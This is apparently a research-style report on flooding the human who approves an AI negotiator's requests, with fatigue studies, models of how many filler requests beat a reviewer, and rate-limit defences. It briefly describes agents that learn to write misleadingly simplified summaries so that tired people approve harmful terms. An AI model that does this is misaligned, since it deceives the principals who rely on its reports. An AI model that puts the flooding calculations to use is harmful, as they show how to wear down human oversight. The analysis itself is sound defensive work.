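Sometimes nobody may have intended to flood the manager with requests. A supplier could instruct its AI agent only to get the best terms it can, and the agent could learn that long lists of changes lead to careless approvals. The manager would have just as much to review as in a deliberate attack. In many cases, then, the bakery will not be able to tell an attack from thorough bargaining, and a defence that relies on identifying the attacker will often fail.

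### Whether anyone has done it

There is no known public case of a counterpart flooding an AI negotiator's principal with approval requests, and no published experiment appears to have tested this tactic. OWASP's list cites real incidents involving Amazon and Replit for supply-chain attacks on AI agents, but it gives only hypothetical scenarios for overwhelming the human in the loop.

Liu's benchmark comes closest to this situation, since it combines a negotiation, a hostile counterpart and a principal who approves some decisions. The counterpart uses six hostile tactics, including very low offers, false deadlines and instructions hidden in its messages, but it never tries to increase the number of approval requests. It would gain nothing by doing so, because each negotiation lasts at most ten turns, asking the principal uses up one of the agent's turns, and the simulated principal follows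 fixed rules and never tires. Pan and colleagues allow only one consultation per turn, and their counterparts don't try to provoke consultations.

Turan simulated a buried-request attack, in which one malicious action arrives among many harmless ones. The stricter rule let the malicious action through sooner. But the actions were computer commands, and the reviewer was a formula Turan chose to represent a human who gets tired.

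The lack of known cases is weak evidence that the attack doesn't happen. Companies have only recently begun to use AI negotiators, and few would publicise a bad contract. A manager who approved the liability change among 59 harmless ones might not learn of it until the first recall, and even then would probably blame careless reading.

Researchers could test the attack without waiting for a real case by adding flooding to Liu's list of tactics, raising the limit on turns and replacing the simulated principal with real people.

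## What repeated requests do to human judgement

In the flour negotiation, the purchasing manager correctly approves 54 harmless changes before reaching the one that makes the bakery pay for a recall. Whether the manager catches the 55th depends partly on how the first 54 have affected their attention. Psychologists have several explanations for why scrutiny declines, and these suggest different remedies. For example, a good night's sleep would solve most of the problem under one explanation but help only a little under another.

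The evidence comes from studies of computer warnings, X-ray images, hospitals, courts and coding agents, not bargaining. In almost all of these studies, no opponent chose what people saw or when. The results therefore show how far attention falls when nobody is trying to lower it, and a counterpart that times its proposals well might reduce it further.

### Warnings that people stop seeing

Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. On the usual account, the brain forms a model of a warning the first time it appears. When the next warning matches the model, the person looks at it less and relies on the model instead, without deciding to.

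People's responses to a repeated warning weaken almost at once. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues showed people security warnings in a brain scanner and found that activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply at the second exposure. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues extended the test to a working week. Fifteen people spent about half an hour a day in a scanner and saw 40 warnings, each four times a day, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Their brain responses and eye movements both declined during each session and recovered only partly overnight.

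Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment to test whether people who look less at warnings make worse decisions. They built an Android app store and had 102 students install and rank three apps every weekday for three weeks. A warning before each installation listed the app's permissions. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must refuse, such as charging purchases to their credit card or deleting their photos. At the start, they rejected 87% of the apps with one of these permissions. After three weeks, the rate had fallen to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same, and to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing colour, layout or animation.

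These students saw fewer than five warnings a day, so they can hardly have been exhausted. Both groups could have noticed that nothing bad happened after a risky installation, so this doesn't readily explain why the group with changing warnings stayed much more careful.

Each warning had a small effect. In Vance and colleagues' statistical model, one more warning cut the odds of a rejection (the chance of rejecting divided by the chance of installing) by about 2.7%. The average student saw 71 warnings, and a 2.7% cut repeated 71 times leaves about a seventh of the original odds. The flour supplier's 60 changes would be a similar number, but they would arrive over a shorter period, and a manager has more at stake than a student earning course credit.

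A repeated-request attack fits this pattern well, because the manager sees the same clause again and again in nearly the same words. In a buried-request attack, the manager has never seen the harmful term before, so habituation would have to carry over from the harmless requests around it. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025) presents evidence that it does. In two field experiments and one brain-imaging experiment, people who had grown used to ordinary notifications also responded less to security warnings that were new to them. This may happen even when people can consciously tell a warning from a notification.

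This study is the closest experimental parallel to filler requests, though no opponent sent the notifications. The effect shrank when the warnings looked different from the notifications or required a different action. A manager gets neither cue when an AI negotiator presents a new label colour and a new liability term in the same box, with the same button.

### Missing what is rarely there

Seldom finding something also makes people more likely to miss it. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of everyday objects, much as an airport screener looks for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

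Experience doesn't protect people from this. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport screeners made the same kind of error. In one, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe had mammogram readers look at the same cancers in two settings. According to *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the readers missed 30% during clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% in a test where it was common.

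People are most likely to miss the rarest targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by game players looking for illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

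Under the strict escalation rule, the liability change in the flour contract is one request in 60, or 1.7%. If the manager behaved like Wolfe's volunteers, they would miss it nearly 30% of the time. Under the looser rule it is one request in six, and they would miss it perhaps 10 to 15% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because a shift of liability can't be recognised at a glance like a tool in a picture.

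Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out how the rarity of targets affects the people searching for them. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from their surroundings did not change reliably. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which suggests that some weaker results were never published, so the true shift is probably smaller.

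If the same holds for contracts, training the manager to recognise liability clauses will not help much, because the manager still knows what one looks like but no longer expects to find one in the next request.

Feedback seems to strengthen this expectation. The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every picture whether they had answered correctly, because people learn how rare the targets are from hundreds of confirmed "nothing there" answers. A manager may wait months to learn whether an approval was a mistake, so the laboratory figures could overstate the effect in negotiation. Caruso and colleagues also describe classification tasks in which people without feedback did the opposite, and began to include milder examples of a category as clear ones became rare. A manager who reacted that way would start objecting to pallet heights, which would slow the deal but might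 defeat the attack.

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* offers another explanation, that people's thoughts drift from the search when they rarely find anything. In both explanations rarity causes the misses, and in a negotiation the counterpart influences how rare harmful requests are. Every filler request the supplier provokes makes the liability change a smaller share of the requests a person reviews.

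### Long watches and ignored drug alerts

Research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for occasional signals, began with wartime radar operators. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and report the rare jumps of twice the usual distance. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

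Findings from vigilance experiments apply only partly to approval requests. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in those experiments appear only briefly, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. An approval request also stays open, and a manager who notices their attention slipping can leave it until the morning. The decline in attention should matter most when the manager clears a long queue in one sitting, which a supplier can encourage by sending 12 changes the day before a deadline.

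Hospital prescribing software is a closer equivalent. It interrupts doctors with warnings about allergies and dangerous drug combinations, which the doctors can override. A 2006 research review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. Many of these overrides were sensible because the alert didn't matter for that patient, so the override rate alone doesn't measure fatigue.

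Jessica Ancker and colleagues tried to separate the causes of alert fatigue in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (2017), using the records of 112 primary care clinicians. Each additional reminder during a patient's visit reduced the likelihood that the clinician would accept a reminder by 30%. Each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats reduced it by 10%. But they found no evidence that a heavy workload had an effect by itself, or that clinicians grew less responsive over time to a newly introduced alert.

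The second of these null results fits poorly with the app store experiment, in which responses to a new warning faded over three weeks. The settings differ in many ways, though, and clinicians may have better reasons than students to keep reading. The finding about repeats applies more directly to negotiation. An alert that a clinician has already dealt with carries little information, and the same is true of a renewal clause that the manager refused last week. In a repeated-request attack, however, the supplier repeats requests on purpose to wear the manager down, which nobody was trying to do to the clinicians.

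### Whether deciding uses up a limited resource

The most popular explanation for careless approvals is decision fatigue, the idea that each decision uses up some of a limited supply of mental energy. Its best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges, who worked in three daily sessions separated by meal breaks. The judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of a session. The rate fell almost to zero by the end and returned to about 65% after a break.

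Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected later that year that the cases were not heard in random order. They found that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Those prisoners won parole far less often, so a run of refusals before lunch might be weak evidence about the judges' state of mind. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for whether prisoners had a lawyer.

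Andreas Glöckner suggested another cause in *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited* (2016). Favourable rulings took about two minutes longer than unfavourable ones. If judges nearing a break avoid starting cases that look long, the last cases in a session will mostly be quick refusals. His simulations showed that this planning could produce much of the reported drop without any fatigue.

Even if the original interpretation is right, it supports the approval fatigue attack less than it seems to. Danziger and colleagues thought that tired judges chose the easier option of leaving the prisoner's situation unchanged. For a purchasing manager, the equivalent is refusing the supplier's change. Tiring the manager would help the supplier only if approving were easier than refusing, as it may be when refusing means another round of talks or explaining the decision to colleagues waiting for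 flour.

The broader theory, known as ego depletion, holds that any effort of self-control, including making choices, leaves people with less self-control for the next task. It has had little support in large replications. Martin Hagger, Nikos Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016) coordinated an experiment in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. People who first did a demanding task performed almost the same on a second task as those who first did an easy one (a difference of 0.04 standard deviations).

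Supporters of the theory objected that the first task had not been demanding in the right way. Kathleen Vohs, who had earlier published evidence that making choices depletes people, then led a test with more carefully chosen procedures in 36 laboratories, with 3,531 participants. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations (Vohs and colleagues, 2021), again too small to distinguish from zero. Neither project asked people to approve anything, so they count against the theory in general but do not directly test decision fatigue. They also do not cast doubt on the effects of ordinary tiredness. The Lapsus$ member's late-night calls relied on lack of sleep, which certainly impairs judgement.

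How the bakery should respond depends on why the manager becomes less careful. If making decisions used up a mental resource that rest restores, the manager could stop after 20 requests, have lunch and come back as careful as before. Spreading the supplier's 60 changes over a week would then remove most of the danger.

Rest does less to break a learned habit. It did help in the app store experiment, where the odds of rejecting a risky app roughly doubled after a gap of a day or more. Yet the students had every night and weekend off, and their rejection rate still fell by 32 percentage points when the warnings always looked the same. Rest also does nothing about rarity, because the manager returns to a queue in which 59 of the 60 requests are still harmless. If habituation and rarity are the main causes, the bakery has to change what reaches the manager, by removing harmless requests or making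 the dangerous ones look different. The evidence for these two causes is much stronger than the evidence for depletion, so changing the requests is more likely to work than rest.

### What people approve when a coding agent asks

Coding agents provide the largest record of people answering an AI system's approval requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

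A high approval rate does not prove fatigue. If 97% of the commands were safe and useful, an attentive user would approve 97% of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed but only 3% of its individual permission requests, which is more telling than the approval rate alone. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but people evidently still refuse requests that give them a real choice.

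Anthropic also ran a controlled test with 1,053 testers hired by a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

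The fall from 17% to 5% is what we would expect from approval fatigue. But more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early, so the prompts that built up during the session explain only a small part of the failure. Many testers may have already formed the habit of approving in earlier work. If managers have the same habit, a supplier may need very few filler requests.

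The true rates are probably less alarming than these. The testers were working in an artificial environment on code that wasn't theirs, and had little reason to care what happened to it. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. It also doesn't report whether testers were randomly assigned to see the command early or late. If they weren't, those who got through many prompts may have been hastier to begin with.

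Even so, this seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing a buried-request attack on real people. The researchers planted one harmful request among genuine ones, though they did not provoke the genuine ones to tire anyone. By contrast, Microsoft found that only about 1% of users accept a simple login prompt on the first try. An unexpected login prompt interrupts whatever the user is doing, while the planted command arrived during a task that kept producing legitimate prompts. A negotiator's requests reach the manager much as the planted command reached the user.

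Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents deleting, overwriting or leaking files, or being able to do so. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt lacked information they needed (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. A request to approve "a revised inspection procedure in clause 31" would leave the flour buyer equally uninformed.

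Zhong and colleagues attribute automatic approval to decision fatigue, because users would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports can't establish this, because someone who switches off the prompts on the first day to save time isn't fatigued, and people mostly post about disasters rather than sessions that went well. The agent's own mistakes (168 reports) and failures in its built-in safeguards (218) also contributed more often than the user's review did. Some reports involve attackers, including 21 in which someone planted instructions for the agent to follow, but Zhong and colleagues' list of causes doesn't include attackers who provoke prompts to wear down the user.

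A manager annoyed by 30 questions about pallets might widen the mandate so that the AI negotiator settles all "logistics terms" alone. The supplier could then add a harmful term under that heading without the manager seeing a request. Strictly speaking, this is no longer an approval fatigue attack, because the manager approved a category of terms and not the harmful term itself, but the same trivial requests would have caused it.

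### Losing the skill to judge

Approving an agent's work may also weaken judgement over months or years. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare moment when it needs correcting. They argue that people who only approve an AI agent's work have fewer occasions to look for evidence or work through a problem themselves. Newcomers may never acquire the expertise that approving requires.

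A purchasing manager who used to negotiate flour contracts knows that a 48-hour limit on rejecting deliveries is dangerous, perhaps because one once caused trouble. A successor who has only answered an AI negotiator's approval requests might read the same sentence with full attention and see nothing wrong. Neither rest nor a redesigned warning would help, because the successor lacks the experience to recognize the danger.

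Mitchell and colleagues present an argument rather than an experiment, and much of their evidence concerns AI use in general. It includes developers' accounts of losing touch with the code they review and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They answer that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is still unfolding. This difference is real but shows only that adapting will be harder, and how quickly approvers lose their skills is still unknown.

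They also describe a feedback loop that needs no hostile counterpart. If developers train agents on user approval as a sign of success, the agents may learn to write confident, simplified summaries that tired people approve quickly. A negotiator trained this way could remain loyal in every other respect and still describe the liability change as a routine update to delivery inspections, which would benefit the supplier.

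## A model of how many requests the attack needs

A counterpart planning an approval fatigue attack has to decide how many requests to provoke. Simple models give a rough estimate and show which facts about the principal matter most. Nobody has measured those facts for people supervising an AI negotiator, so the numbers below either come from login security and coding agents or are assumptions.

### Asking until one request succeeds

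In a repeated-request attack, the supplier needs only one mistake. Suppose the purchasing manager approves the renewal clause by mistake with probability p each time it arrives, and that each decision is independent of the others. The chance that the manager refuses it n times in a row is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one approval is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, the attack succeeds about 10% of the time with ten requests and 63% of the time with a hundred. The supplier would need 69 requests for an even chance of success.

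The 1% is Weinert's figure for users who accept a login prompt on the first try. People seem to approve harmful requests much more often when an AI agent makes them during its work. In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who relied on runtime prompts approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw (40%). The wording of the request also matters. Participants in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) approved 55% of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 24% with one designed around the action's consequences.

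At p = 40%, an attack with three requests would succeed 78% of the time. That figure is probably too high if the attacker keeps requesting the same clause, because a manager who has refused it once already knows what is wrong with it.

### Why the decisions are not independent

The formula overstates the attack's chance of success if some users approve prompts more readily than others. Weinert's 1% is an average over many users. It could mean that every user has a 1% chance of approving each prompt, or that one user in a hundred always approves and the rest never do. A hundred prompts would succeed against 63% of users in the first case but only 1% in the second. Real users fall somewhere between, and for a given average p, any variation between them lowers the success rate of repeated requests.

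Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found large differences of this kind among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code submitted by AI agents. Fifty-two never approved a submission, and five approved every one. Some of this variation must come from differences in the code they received, since the study counted all approvals, not only mistaken ones.

Data on real login attacks fit the formula only loosely. Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA?* analyses 15,000 attacks recorded between June 2023 and May 2024. Users accepted 5% of them, and most of those who accepted had received between one and five prompts. With p = 1%, the formula gives five prompts a 4.9% chance of success. But very few of the users who gave in had received 20 to 50 prompts, and Cisco Talos thinks attackers usually try a few and move on to the next user. We can therefore learn little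 from the data about whether a hundredth prompt would work. Prompts also failed most often because nobody answered them within 60 seconds, and users can't mistakenly accept a prompt they never see.

Fatigue has the opposite effect, because p rises as requests accumulate. If p started at 1% and rose by 0.1 percentage points with each request, an attack of fifty requests would succeed 83% of the time, compared with 39% if p stayed at 1%. Yu and colleagues found that reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. The agents' code may have improved over those months, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

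A manager can also become harder to fool. After refusing the renewal clause three times, they may recognise it at a glance and refuse it without thinking, so a fourth request would gain the supplier almost nothing. Suppliers can make the clause harder to recognise by rewording it, which takes little effort.

### Hiding one harmful request among many

In a buried-request attack, the harmful request arrives only once, so what matters is how alert the manager is when it comes. Turan modelled this for coding agents with a formula for the reviewer's reliability, meaning the probability of catching a harmful request:

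reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, load − C))

The load is the number of requests the reviewer has handled so far, and C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches everything until the load exceeds C. Each request after that lowers reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With C = 25, reliability falls to 50% at the 50th request and 20% at the 65th.

How fast the load grows depends on the escalation rule. In Turan's system, each command gets a risk score from 0 to 100. Fixed rules score the clear-cut commands, and a language model scores the doubtful ones. The reviewer sees every command that scores above a threshold. The strict rule described earlier uses a threshold of 10 and sends the reviewer 88% of harmless commands, while the looser one uses a threshold of 35 and sends 26%.

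Suppose an attacker hides one harmful command behind 50 fillers. Under the strict rule, 44 of the fillers reach the reviewer. The harmful command is the 45th request, 20 over the reviewer's capacity, so it gets through 40% of the time. Under the looser rule, only 13 fillers reach the reviewer, who is not yet fatigued and catches the harmful command.

Turan calls the looser rule "load-aware" because it takes the reviewer's limits into account. It works until the attacker sends about 100 fillers. At 110, the harmful command gets through 10% of the time, and by 250 the rate reaches its maximum of 80%. To use up the reviewer's capacity, C, an attacker must send C divided by the share of fillers that the rule passes on to the reviewer. That is about 28 fillers under the strict rule and 96 under the looser one. By this calculation, the looser rule gives more than three times as much headroom, whereas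 Turan puts it at roughly twice as much.

In the flour contract, the liability change was the manager's 55th request under the strict rule. A manager who behaved like Turan's reviewer would miss it 60% of the time. The looser rule produced only six requests, so the same manager would certainly catch the change if the negotiator asked about it. In Turan's flooding simulation, the harmful command always reaches the reviewer, so the simulation leaves out the risk that the negotiator accepts the change without asking. With that risk included, the looser rule is still safer if the negotiator recognises such changes more than 40% of the time.

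### Why asking about everything can be less safe

Turan also ran a simulation that counts both the dangerous actions that the rule allows without asking and those that a tired reviewer approves. It used 125 commands, 83 of which Turan had personally labelled as needing approval or blocking. In every case, the safest policy was to ask about some of the commands and allow the rest without asking.

| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through when asking about everything |
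|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The failure rates were very high because the commands were difficult and two thirds of them were dangerous. A normal contract negotiation would contain far fewer harmful terms.

This pattern occurs because attention spent on one request is no longer available for the next. Suppose the reviewer is past capacity and one harmful request is still to come. Asking the reviewer about another term reduces the chance of catching that request by two percentage points. Asking is worthwhile only if the term's own chance of being harmful, multiplied by the reviewer's current reliability, is more than 2%. If the reviewer's reliability has fallen to 60%, the term needs more than about a 3.3% chance of being harmful, which is far higher than the chance for a new label colour on a pallet.

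*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) reports a similar but weaker result from a different simulation, in which each prompt during a ten-task session made approval of the next one more likely. Attacks succeeded 35% of the time when the system asked about everything, 62% when it never asked, and 31% when it asked only about amounts of money and new payees. Most of the successful attacks under this last policy came from actions it allowed without asking. The ranking of the policies also changed with the assumed strength of fatigue.

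Neither simulation involved people. Turan states that the reliability curve is an assumption and that the benefit of asking less follows directly from it. The curve also leaves out recovery after a break and differences in difficulty, so a request about a delivery time tires reviewers as much as one about a clause with two definitions and an appendix.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that a fresh reviewer always catches the harmful term. In Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command, only about 17% of testers refused it even early in a session. If purchasing managers behave similarly, the harmful term will usually get through without any filler requests, and a rule that keeps the manager fresh will achieve much less than Turan's figures suggest.

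A company could replace the assumed curve with a measured one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends inserting known-bad items into the approval queue and recording how many the reviewers catch. The bakery could plant fake harmful terms at different points in a long queue and compare the catch rates. But to measure each rate to within ten percentage points, it would need about 100 planted terms at each point, which is a lot for one purchasing manager. The planted terms would also make harmful requests more common, and so easier to notice.

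### A reader who calculates the cost

Even a principal who never got tired might decide that reading requests costs more than it saves. The following model is only an illustration, and its prices are invented.

Suppose that reading a request carefully costs r and always reveals whether it is harmful, and that approving the harmful one costs L. The counterpart sends one harmful request and n fillers in random order, and the principal knows it. Each request then has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being the harmful one, so reading it saves L/(n + 1) on average. Reading is worthwhile as long as

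L/(n + 1) > r, or equivalently n + 1 < L/r

Suppose the harmful term would cost the principal L = $2,000 and reading each request costs r = $25, so L/r is 80. If the counterpart sends 79 fillers along with the harmful request, reading all 80 costs $2,000, the same as accepting the harmful term. With one more filler, the principal would lose less by approving everything unread.

Confusing wording lowers this limit by making each request more expensive to read. At $100 a request, the limit is 19 fillers. If the principal were sure that only one request was harmful, they could stop reading after finding it, which would raise the limit to about 158 fillers at $25 a request.

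The model suggests that the manager in the flour negotiation should read everything, because reading all 60 changes costs only €90 and a recall of contaminated bread would cost far more. A manager who approves the liability change unread has made a mistake, and fatigue explains it better than a wish to save money. Smaller terms are easier to exploit. If the supplier hid a €50 charge among the 60 changes, reading them all to find it would cost more than the charge.

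So far the principal could only read or approve unread. Rasmusen (2001), in *Explaining Incomplete Contracts as the Result of Contract-Reading Costs*, adds a third choice, refusing unread, and lets the writer of a clause respond to the reader's habits. The writer would always cheat if the reader always accepted unread, but would never cheat if the reader always read, which would make reading pointless. In equilibrium, each side is unpredictable, and the share of misleading clauses equals the cost of reading divided by the loss. With the figures above, that is one clause in 80. The counterpart includes just enough harmful terms to leave the principal equally well off reading or not reading.

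At these prices, this equilibrium exists only if each honest clause is worth at least $25.32 to the reader. Filler is worth roughly nothing to the principal, so it makes sense to refuse a large set of pointless changes without reading them. To prevent this, the supplier can make the changes a condition of the deal, so that refusing them might leave the bakery without flour.

Katz (1990) argues in *Your Terms or Mine?* that the traditional rule binding people to fine print they haven't read does little to make them read it.

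### If the principal treats volume as a warning

The calculation above assumes the principal is certain that one request is harmful, but most principals will start out believing that the counterpart is probably honest. If q is the chance that a set of requests contains a harmful one, reading is worthwhile only while q · L/(n + 1) is greater than r. With the same values of L and r, a principal who puts q at 10% should stop reading once the set contains seven fillers.

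If the principal becomes more suspicious as requests accumulate, q rises with n, and reading remains worthwhile for longer lists. But q cannot exceed 100%, so with one harmful request the limit is still 79 fillers. The limit disappears only if the principal expects longer lists to contain proportionally more harmful requests. When every request has more than a 1.25% chance (r divided by L) of being harmful, reading is worthwhile however many requests there are.

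Volume alone rarely justifies that much suspicion. In the earlier example, a supplier that sent 50 changes had only about a 17% chance of being an attacker. If the harmful term costs $2,000, reading a change would save only $6.72 on average but cost $25.

Suspicion has more effect on the choice between approving and refusing changes without reading them. Approving all 50 changes gives the principal an expected loss of about $336. Refusing them all is better if the honest changes and the goodwill lost by refusing are together worth less than that.

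*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system that responds to a flood of requests with measures short of refusal, either narrowing what the agent may do or bringing in a second approver. If two managers each missed a harmful term 40% of the time and their mistakes were independent, both would miss it only 16% of the time. But two people reading the same 50 changes would probably tire together, so the real improvement would be smaller.

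Treating volume as evidence of an attack also penalises honest suppliers. *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco, 2023) models a designer who chooses both the quality and the complexity of a product that a buyer can accept or reject. In the model, bad products need not be complex, and products become both better and more complex when the designer's interests are closer to the buyer's. A long list of changes could likewise come from a supplier trying to fit the contract to the bakery's needs.

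In the worst case, even honest suppliers stop proposing new clauses. This happens in a second equilibrium of Rasmusen's model, in which the reader distrusts every new clause and refuses it unread. The bakery would avoid hidden terms but would also miss useful clauses, such as a cheaper delivery schedule.

### When flooding pays the counterpart

A counterpart gains from flooding only if the extra chance of approval is worth more than the cost of the requests and the risk of losing the deal. Let G be what the harmful term is worth to the counterpart, and V its profit from the rest of the deal. The harmful term has a chance s₀ of approval when it arrives alone and s when it arrives with n fillers. Each filler costs c to write, and the flood adds a probability d that the principal walks away. Flooding beats sending the harmful term alone if

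(s − s₀) · G > n · c + d · (V + s · G)

The left side is the expected gain from more approvals. The right side is the cost of writing the fillers plus the expected loss if the deal collapses.

Suppose the harmful term is worth $2,000 to the counterpart, the rest of the deal is worth $10,000 and each filler costs one cent. In Turan's model with the strict rule, 50 fillers cost 50 cents in total and raise the chance of approval from zero to 40%, which is worth $800. Flooding is therefore profitable as long as it adds less than about a 7% chance of losing the deal. Because fillers cost so little, fear of losing the deal is the only real deterrent.

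A small flood is the worst choice in Turan's model. The first 28 or so fillers annoy the principal but don't raise the chance of approval, because the reviewer is still within capacity. Each one after that adds about 1.8 percentage points to the chance of approval, until the reviewer reaches the floor at around 73 fillers. A counterpart that floods therefore does best by sending about 73, which brings the chance of approval to 80%. The flood is then worthwhile even if it adds a 13% chance of losing the deal.

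Flooding also gains the counterpart little when the principal is already careless. If a manager would approve the harmful term 83% of the time when it arrived alone, as Anthropic's testers did with the dangerous command early in a session, even a flood that made approval certain would add only 17 percentage points. That increase is worth $340, and flooding would be worthwhile only if the added risk of losing the deal stayed below 3%, so the counterpart would do better to send the term without filler.

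In a repeated-request attack, the counterpart can decide after each refusal whether to ask again. With p at 1%, another request for the $2,000 term has an expected value of $20. On a $10,000 deal, asking again is worthwhile only if it raises the risk of losing the deal by less than about 0.2 percentage points. A tenth request for the same clause would probably irritate most buyers enough to raise the risk by more than that.

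After a few refusals, the login attackers in Cisco Talos's data could try somebody else, which took less effort than persisting. A supplier negotiating with one bakery doesn't have that option, but one with thousands of customers could propose the harmful clause once to each of them and collect from those who approve it, without wearing anybody down.

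## Rate limits and lockouts

A rate limit caps how many of an AI negotiator's approval requests can reach its principal in a given time. It works against flooding even when the principal cannot tell whether the counterpart is hostile, which is often the case. Its main drawback is that it ignores what the requests contain, so it can hold back an important question along with the filler.

### The token bucket

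Computer networks often use an algorithm called a token bucket to stop a sender from overloading a connection. An AI negotiator could use it in the same way:

1. The bucket holds up to b tokens and starts full.
2. New tokens arrive at a steady rate, q. A token that arrives when the bucket is full disappears.
3. The negotiator has to spend one token to send an approval request.
4. If the bucket is empty, the negotiator can't send the request.

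In a period of length T, the negotiator can spend the tokens that were already in the bucket (at most b) and those that arrive during the period (at most qT). The principal therefore receives at most

b + qT

requests. A networking textbook chapter, *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, shows this limit as a line on a graph. The line starts at height b and rises at the refill rate, and the running total of what the sender has sent can never cross it.

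Suppose the bakery lets a supplier trigger three approval requests at once, plus one more every four working hours. In a 40-hour week, the manager receives at most 3 + 40/4 = 13 requests from that supplier. The initial three would have covered the whole purchase of cardboard boxes, so an ordinary supplier might never notice the limit. The limit has to count only working hours. If it counted all hours, the weekly maximum would be 45, and some requests could arrive at night.

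Under this limit, the 60 changes to the flour contract would take at least 228 working hours, or nearly six weeks, to reach the manager. The liability change, the 55th, would arrive in the sixth week. The manager would be better rested by then, but would still have approved 54 harmless changes in a row, and rest only partly undoes the habit of approving.

The limit also slows a repeated-request attack without stopping it. If the manager has a 1% chance of approving the renewal clause by mistake each time, 13 requests in the first week give the supplier a 12% chance of success. After 43 requests over four weeks, the chance is 35%.

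Counting requests does little to limit confusing ones, since a clause that takes five minutes to understand uses one token, the same as a new label colour. Networks usually count bytes instead of packets, so larger packets use more tokens. In Linux's version, even the smallest packet uses some tokens because it briefly occupies the connection, as Arch Linux's *TC(8)* explains.

The bakery could similarly require one token for every 20 seconds of expected reading time. A clause that takes five minutes to read would then need 15 tokens, and the request could never be sent unless the bucket held at least that many. But a bucket of that size would also let 15 trivial requests through at once. The negotiator would have to estimate reading times too, and a supplier could look for short clauses that are hard to understand.

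Finally, a limit on sending requests doesn't control when the manager reads them. The textbook chapter notes that traffic can stay within a limit at one point in a network and exceed it further along, where packets have piled up. A manager who returns from a week's holiday could find 13 requests from one supplier, all within the limit, and clear them in one sitting.

### Limits per counterpart and in total

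If the bakery negotiates with ten suppliers and limits each of them to 13 requests a week, the manager could still receive 130. With k counterparts, the maximum is

k(b + qT)

which grows with every new counterpart. They could also all use their initial allowance on Monday morning, which would put 30 requests in front of the manager at once.

The bakery therefore needs a second bucket for the manager's total load. If this bucket has capacity B and refill rate Q, the manager receives at most B + QT requests in time T, however many suppliers there are. With a capacity of five and a refill rate of one per working hour, the manager would receive at most 45 requests in a 40-hour week.

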